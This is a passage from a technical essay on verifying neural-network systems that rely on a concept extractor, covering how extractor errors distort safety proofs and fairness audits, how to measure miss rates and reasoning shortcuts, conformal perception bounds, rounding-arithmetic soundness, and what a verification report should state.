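If a pedestrian extractor detects red lights instead of pedestrians only at night, a proof that the car stops for pedestrians establishes that it stops for pedestrians by day and at red lights by night. Readers need to know when the extractor makes this error to interpret the result correctly, but the verification condition doesn't include that information.

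### Misassigned groups

A fairness property uses the extractor to assign people to groups. Suppose a bank's network approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups are the same size. The parity ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the common threshold of 0.8.

Suppose the extractor assigns a quarter of each group to the other one, regardless of the bank's decisions. The people it labels A are then three quarters A and one quarter B, so their approval rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. The people it labels B have a rate of 45%. The ratio is 45/55, or 0.82. A solver would correctly prove that the network meets the threshold for the extractor's groups, even though the ratio for the real groups is still 0.67.

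If the extractor misassigns a share e of each group in this way, the gap between the approval rates shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. In this example, an error rate of just over 22% is enough for the network to pass. To be sure of a true ratio of 0.8 with a quarter of each group misassigned and the same overall approval rate, the checking party would have to require a measured ratio of about 0.895.

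But this correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the decisions. If each group has 100 people and the extractor mislabels five approved members of A and five rejected members of B, the measured rates are again 55% and 45%, so an error rate of 5% has the same effect as 25% did before. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the extractor and the bank's network use the same photograph, and whatever in it affects the network's decision may also affect the extractor's label.

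Errors that are correlated with the decisions can also exaggerate a gap. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an example with two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 residents from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the lender approves all of them. The poor one has the reverse mix, and the lender rejects everyone. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. If an auditor assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood, the measured rates are 100% and 0%, so a gap of 40 percentage points becomes 100. This misassigns 30% of each group. If those errors had been unrelated to approval, the measured gap would have been 16 points.

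The problem has had legal consequences. US lenders often may not ask applicants about race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. Chen and colleagues note that regulators used this method to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and that later studies found it overstated disparities. Chen and colleagues tested a location-only version on about 17 million mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. Assigning each person to a single group overstated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while counting each person partly in every group, in proportion to the estimated probabilities, understated it.

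Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separated the two effects using records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, matched with average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. With self-reported race, Black voters faced monthly premiums $2.66 higher than white voters did. A method that inferred race from names and addresses labelled about 65% of Black voters correctly. Mixing the groups alone would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, much as in the bank example. But Xin and colleagues measured a gap of $3.42 with the inferred labels, because the method's errors varied with the racial and economic make-up of neighbourhoods, which is also related to premiums. After they adjusted for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the inferred labels still overstated the gap, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

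An exact calculation of parity over inferred groups would reproduce these distortions exactly, and they generally cannot be undone afterwards. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus and Mao, 2019) shows that proxies for group membership generally do not determine the common measures of disparity.

In the bank example, suppose the checking party knows only that the measured approval rates are 55% for A and 45% for B, and that a quarter of the people under each label belong to the other group. If the misassigned people labelled A were all rejected and those labelled B were all approved, the true rates are 80% for A and 20% for B. In the opposite case, they are 30% for A and 70% for B. The true ratio of B's rate to A's could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.33.

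Chen and colleagues show that weighting people by their probability of group membership gives the correct gap if group membership is independent of the decision given the proxy's information. Location alone often fails this condition, but an extractor that uses the whole photograph satisfies it when the network under verification computes its decision from the same photograph. A checking party could therefore state parity using the extractor's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers. Those probabilities would have to be correct, which is a demanding requirement for a neural network.

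### Whether the proof is still worth having

Zheng and colleagues point out that in systems that turn sensor data into symbols, an error in that step can invalidate the reasoning that follows even when the output is in the right format. Later verification is therefore meaningful only under the assumptions that the step establishes. A sceptic could go further and call the proof worthless, since nobody needs to know whether a car brakes when a particular network outputs "yes".

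If the extractor gets a concept wrong, the proof still holds exactly for the definition it was given. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* treats its own results this way. If someone later discovers that the extractor misses snow-covered signs, the theorem is still true, but the conclusion about real signs changes. The new miss rate gives the new limit on that conclusion, so the solver doesn't need to run again.

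The sceptic's better argument is that the proof adds nothing to what testing shows about average performance on pictures like those in the test set. To use the limit, the checking party needs the extractor's miss rate, and measuring it takes labelled pictures of real signs. The checking party could instead run the steering network on those pictures and count its failures. Every failure is also a miss, so there can't be more failures than misses. The direct test therefore gives a figure at least as good as the proof's, without needing a solver.

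The proof is more useful where direct testing is difficult. A global proof combined with a stable extractor covers every small change an attacker might make to a sign, which testing can't do. A regulator could also measure one reference extractor carefully, in snow, at night and in several countries, and the resulting limits would apply to every steering network verified against that extractor. The search for the network's remaining failures at real signs can also be restricted to signs the extractor misses, which in the first example means checking 1,000 frames instead of 20,000.

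Calling a proof worthless therefore seems too harsh when the extractor detects the right concept but misses some cases. It is fair when the proof is nearly vacuous, or when the extractor detects a different concept and the property depends on the difference between the two. In the latter case, the proof can even guarantee dangerous behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that components such as extractors come with a written contract stating the conditions under which they should work, such as weather and sensor quality. The component would output "unknown" when those conditions fail or its uncertainty is too high. In the stop-sign example, suppose the extractor outputs "unknown" for four fifths of the signs it now misses. The checking party can then ask for a proof that the car brakes unless the extractor outputs "no". That proof would lower the limit on failures from 5% of signs to 1%,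 but the car would also have to brake at every "unknown" on an empty road.

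## Checking a supplied extractor

The limits in the previous section depend on the extractor's error rates, and a checking party has good reason not to rely on the supplier's figures. A party with labelled images can measure the rates itself. If it knows only the rules the supplier trained with, it can still work out which wrong concepts those rules allowed.

### Measuring misses and false alarms

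Suppose the checking party collects n independently chosen images of stop signs on the roads it cares about, and the extractor detects the sign in every one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. With 3,000 images, the checking party can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. If the extractor misses five of the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.35%.

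If signs appear in 2% of frames, finding 3,000 signs means looking through about 150,000 randomly chosen frames. Labelling only the frames in which the extractor reports a sign would be much quicker, but it would reveal only false alarms, not misses. Taking many frames from the same video doesn't help much either. If 3,000 frames show only 60 different signs, they may provide little more information than 60 independent images, for which the limit is about 5%.

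The result also applies only to the kind of images in the sample. If the extractor misses nothing in 3,000 summer images, its miss rate in snow is still unknown, and a limit of 0.1% for snow requires another 3,000 images with snow. Checking more concepts also increases the number of images needed for each one. If a property uses all 21 concepts of the BDD-OIA dashcam images and the checking party wants 95% confidence in all 21 limits at once, it needs about 6,000 images per concept instead of 3,000. False alarms require the same calculation with images that lack the concept, which are usually easier to find.

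An extractor can confuse two concepts and still have a low error rate on each. If every test image with a pedestrian also has a red light, and vice versa, an extractor that swaps the two concepts makes no errors. The test set therefore needs images that show each concept without the other. For 21 concepts, there are 420 (21 × 20) combinations of one concept present and another absent.

The benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, called rsbench, includes two tools for finding confusions. One is a confusion matrix, a table of how often the extractor reports each combination of concepts for each true combination. The other is a score for *concept collapse*,

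1 − (number of combinations the extractor reports) / (number of combinations in total).

In the driving example with pedestrians and red lights, an extractor that reports only "red light" whenever the car must stop uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. An extractor that swaps the two concepts uses all four, so its collapse is 0. Low collapse is therefore weak evidence of good concepts. On the coloured-shapes task, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00 but a concept F1 score of only 0.35.

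### Counting the shortcuts that the rules allow

If the supplier trained its extractor on labels and rules, the checking party can look for possible reasoning shortcuts without any images. The procedure in rsbench, countrss, turns the question into a counting problem:

1. Represent the unknown concept remapping as a table of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each pair of a true concept value and a reported value. A 1 means that the extractor turns the first into the second.
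2. Require each true value to become exactly one reported value, and restrict which concepts can affect each other.
3. For every combination of concepts in the training data, require the rules to give the remapped combination the correct label.
4. Pass these requirements to a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula.

The intended mapping is always a solution, so having more than one solution means that shortcuts exist. The method assumes that an image determines its true concepts and that the rules give each combination of concepts exactly one label.

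Bortolotti and colleagues counted the solutions for two rules about three yes/no concepts. When the training data contained all eight combinations, there were 6 solutions for the rule "all three are present" and 24 for "an odd number are present". With a single training example, the count for the odd-number rule rose to 192. The count for the all-present rule rose to 48 if the example had a positive label and to 336 if it had a negative one. Bortolotti and colleagues call all of these solutions shortcuts, but the counts include the intended mapping. For example, the 6 solutions are the six ways of matching three outputs to three concepts, one of which is correct.

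Under the driving rule, 27 remappings preserve every label, but only two of them, the intended one and the swap, meet the restriction in step 2 that each output depends on a different true concept. All five published counts match the number of remappings under this restriction. The restricted count excludes an extractor that reports "red light" for every reason to stop, because that output depends on both concepts. A count of 1 is therefore reassuring only if the extractor's architecture enforces the same restriction.

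The checking party also needs to know which combinations occurred in training, and a supplier without concept labels may not know this. Assuming that all of them occurred can make the count too low but never too high, because each combination missing from training removes a requirement. So if the count is above 1 under this assumption, the true count is also above 1, but a count of 1 may be too low.

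### Testing whether the rules fix the concepts

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* describes a related test of whether the training rules allow only one way of naming the extractor's outputs. The test treats the outputs as unnamed categories and searches for alternative namings that the rules also allow.

One of its examples has five categories for images of the digits 0 to 4, and four sums as training data: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The algorithm first checks that the intended naming satisfies all four sums. It then excludes that naming and uses a solver to search for another that also satisfies them. The solver uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can list every solution to a set of rules. If there is no other solution, the intended naming is unique.

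In this case there are two alternatives. For example, a network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. But the published algorithm considers only one-to-one namings, and this one uses "3" twice, so the algorithm would report that the task has no shortcuts. Whoever checks the extractor shouldn't assume that namings are one-to-one without evidence, because trained extractors do merge concepts, as DeepProbLog did with digits.

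The team ran both versions on eight tasks from rsbench. The last column of the table shows how many outputs their repair method had to name before no alternatives remained, starting from the version that allows merging.

| Task | Outputs | Alternatives, merging allowed | Alternatives, one-to-one | Outputs named in repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
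| Sums of even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Systems of digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Dashcam images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| Computer-generated traffic scenes | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |
| Rendered 3D objects | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
| Coloured shapes | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |

Each analysis took at most about half a second. The solver stopped at 10,000 alternatives, so the true numbers for the driving tasks could be far higher. But the team used only two to eight artificial examples for each of the last four tasks and simplified the coloured shapes. Real training data would add requirements and could rule out many alternatives. The table is therefore better evidence about the digit tasks than about driving.

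Searching only for swapped pairs can miss shortcuts, though it is simpler. The paper gives an example with three categories, where the second must be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, counting from 2 back to 0. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but moving all three names one step in this cycle satisfies both rules. In general, deciding whether the naming is unique is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. An alternative naming is easy to check once the solver has found it.

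Both methods model an extractor that makes the same substitution every time. Neither can show whether the extractor confuses pedestrians with red lights only at night, or whether it learned a shortcut at all. They are most useful for deciding which labelled images to collect.

### What can be repaired, and at what cost

The repair method in *Constraint-Based Analysis* finds an alternative naming, picks an output on which it differs from the intended one, and adds a rule that fixes the name of that output. It repeats this until no alternative remains. One or two names were enough for the digit tasks. For the dashcam images, the method had to name all 21 outputs, so it saved no work compared with naming every concept from the start.

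It failed on two tasks within the limit of 100 rounds, although 21 rounds should always be enough for 21 outputs, because in each round it names an output that earlier rounds left open. The team's program may differ from the published algorithm. Choosing outputs at random worked in 80% of runs on the rendered objects, with about seven names added.

Choosing the right questions can reduce how many a person must answer. With four categories and the two rules "the first and last add up to 3" and "the middle two add up to 3", there are eight possible one-to-one namings. If a person identifies the first category as 0, the last must be 3 and only two namings remain, so one more answer determines the naming. Someone checking a finished extractor can use the same approach to find out which naming it has learned, but should test more than one image per category because a real network may be inconsistent.

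If the extractor consistently swaps two concepts, the checking party can exchange their names in the specification and run the solver again, without retraining the extractor. Merged concepts are harder to fix because renaming cannot separate them, so the supplier has to train the extractor further.

Concept labels are the most dependable way to do this, and Bortolotti and colleagues call them the only general and certain remedy. The supplier may not need labels for every concept. In the driving example, if only pedestrians are labelled, the remaining shortcuts are wrong only about red lights, which is good enough for the property "stop if there is a pedestrian". Someone checking a particular property can therefore ask for labels on the concepts it mentions.

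Another option is to train the extractor on additional rules or tasks. Adding the ambulance rule, for example, has the same effect as labelling pedestrians, but the supplier needs examples of what drivers do in emergencies instead of pedestrian labels, and these may be hard to collect. The new task must also distinguish between the concepts that the extractor confuses, so more examples of cars stopping at red lights would not help.

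Processing each concept separately can also rule out shortcuts, but only if the training data are varied enough. In the rsbench task with rendered objects, an extractor that processes one object at a time can still classify blue cones as red pyramids if the training data leave out some combinations of colour and shape. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing shortcuts without extensive annotation is still an open problem.

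An easier aim is for the extractor's probabilities to show which concepts it cannot tell apart. Suppose the training label for an image is "stop", which fits a pedestrian, a red light or both. An extractor with no further information should give each of these three cases a probability of 1/3, so each concept would be present with probability 2/3. But many neuro-symbolic models treat concepts as independent. Two independent concepts with probability 2/3 are both absent with probability 1/9, so the model would give the correct label a probability of only 8/9. Training therefore pushes the model to become certain of at least one concept, even though the label provides no basis for choosing between them.

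BEARS, a 2024 method that *Constraint-Based Analysis* describes as uncertainty-aware, uses Bayesian estimation to detect and reduce shortcuts. Such a method can show a supplier where to focus its labelling. The checking party still needs labelled images to measure whether the reported uncertainty matches the actual errors.

### Carrying measured error into the proof

Some extractors estimate a quantity, such as the distance to a stop sign, and a proof can allow for measured errors in the estimate. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. Zheng and colleagues cite it as an example of how such limits could be written into the contract for a perception component.

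The basic method has three steps:

1. Run the whole system N times and record the largest perception error in each run.
2. Sort these N errors and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of failure. With 1,500 runs and α = 5%, this is the 1,426th smallest.
3. Use a verifier to compute every state the system could reach if the perception error never exceeds this value.

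A new run's largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α, here 95%. The system can leave the computed states only if the error exceeds the limit at some point. If none of the computed states is unsafe, the system stays safe with probability at least 95%, although the verifier never analysed the perception network.

A single limit for all situations is often too loose, for example when camera images are sharp at low speed and blurred at high speed. Waite and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and compute a separate limit for each. The regions must share the 5%, because a large error in any one of them breaks the guarantee. With seven regions, equal shares and 1,500 runs that visit all of them, each limit is the 1,491st smallest error in that region.

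Geng, Waite and colleagues extended the method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) and tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to gain momentum on one hill to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from a picture. Of 4,000 simulated runs, they used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the limits and 2,000 as a test. Depending on the regions, 94.7% to 96.1% of the test runs stayed within the limits, which fits the 95% target.

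With seven regions, the computed position ranges were about 21% narrower in total than the best result from an older method, which sets a limit for each moment instead of each region. But the computation took 256 hours instead of 48, because the verifier has to follow separate branches when the car could be in more than one region.

The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are known, that the runs are independent, and that new runs come from the same distribution as the measured ones. The team added a kind of blur to the pictures that was absent from the network's training data. The guarantee covers this blur because the measured runs included it, but it does not cover fog, which they did not include. The measured runs must also use the same controller as the final system, because a different controller would take the car through different states. Waite and colleagues leave for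 future work both other controllers and the step from simulation to reality. A regulator that measured a reference extractor in one car could not assume that the resulting 95% guarantee holds for another.

Yes/no concepts need a different error measure. If the recorded error is 1 for any run with a miss and 0 otherwise, the limit is 0 only when about 95% of runs contain no misses. An extractor that misses 5% of frames at random would miss at least once in 99% of runs with 90 frames of the same sign, so the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing. A checking party could instead record the largest number of consecutive misses in each run. If the limit is then four frames, it remains to prove that the car still stops in time when it reacts four frames late.

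### Exact and deployed arithmetic

Solvers usually analyse the exact version of a network rather than the rounded one that runs in a car. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that these are different mathematical objects and prove that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but unsound for the deployed one. The result of a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and software, and even from one run to the next. Running the solver with higher precision doesn't solve the problem, because the car still runs the rounded version.

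If the supplier is honest, the two versions normally differ only slightly, and the difference matters mainly when an output is close to a threshold. A dishonest supplier could make them differ much more. Szász and colleagues found that networks designed to do this could mislead every verifier they tested.

The difference is a particular problem for a supplied extractor. The argument that a verified car fails only where the extractor misses a sign requires the proof and the error rates to concern the same function. If the checking party measures misses on an ordinary computer while the solver analyses the exact version, an extractor could detect every sign in the test and hardly any in the proof, making the proof close to vacuous.

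The checking party can avoid this for the extractor by measuring misses on the version that the solver analyses. Evaluating a few thousand labelled images with guaranteed bounds on the rounding error is slow but feasible, and the extractor may never need to run in the car. The network under verification must run there, so its proof must also account for the car's arithmetic.

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which a result about exact numbers carries over to single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic. The first is that the network's weights and inputs are multiples of suitable binary fractions and the sums stay small enough. Because single precision represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, no rounding then occurs and the order of additions doesn't matter. Trained weights will rarely meet this condition. The second, which is more realistic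 for a trained network, is that the exact output clears the decision threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used these conditions to certify 12 of 15 small networks whose weights a language model had written directly. The guarantees assume particular machine settings and do not hold under 16-bit arithmetic.

### What a verification report should contain

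Someone who reads "the car brakes at stop signs: verified" cannot tell which stop signs, which car software or which extractor the result concerns. Zheng and colleagues list what the contract for a perception component should specify, including the meaning and units of its outputs, the period for which they are valid, their uncertainty and origin, and what happens when the component cannot decide. Combined with the checks above, this suggests the following contents:

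| Item | What to state | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | A fingerprint of each network file, including any model of typical inputs | The supplier replaces the extractor and the old proof appears to cover the new one |
| Concept definition | What counts as a stop sign (one half covered by snow, or one on the back of a lorry), the detection threshold and the treatment of "unknown" | Supplier and reader have different signs in mind |
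| Property | The exact formula that the solver proved | A summary in words hides a missing condition |
| Input domain | The region of inputs that the proof covers, and the share of real sign images inside it | Readers assume that the proof covers every road |
| Error rates | Misses and false alarms with sample sizes, confidence levels, places and conditions | Nobody can calculate how often the car may fail |
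| Training of the concepts | Concept labels, or labels and rules, with any shortcuts that the rules allow | A confusion between two concepts goes unnoticed |
| Arithmetic | Exact or rounded numbers, and the hardware and settings for each result | The proof and the tests concern different functions |

*Spec2Weights* shows a good way to describe the input domain. For each certified network, it lists the conditions on the input, what the network does when an input violates them, and a quick way to detect the violation. For example, one network gives the correct day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399. It returns some weekday for an invalid date without a warning, so the user should validate the date first. No equally simple check can establish that a street scene resembles the images in a test set. The report can at least name the camera, countries, seasons and times of day, so that a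 reader can recognise when a car is operating outside those conditions.

With this information, a reader can turn the proof into a statement about real signs. Suppose the proof covers all inputs, and the extractor detected the sign in all 3,000 independent test images from German roads in daylight. The reader can then conclude with 95% confidence that the car fails to brake in fewer than 0.1% of frames with a stop sign under those conditions, provided that its deployed arithmetic gives the same decisions as the exact network. If the car is sold in Norway, the checking party has to measure the extractor's miss rate there but can keep the proof. If the developer retrains the steering network, the developer needs a new proof but can keep the measured miss rate, as long as the new network doesn't change which frames the camera records. A new version of the extractor requires both a new proof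 and a new measurement.
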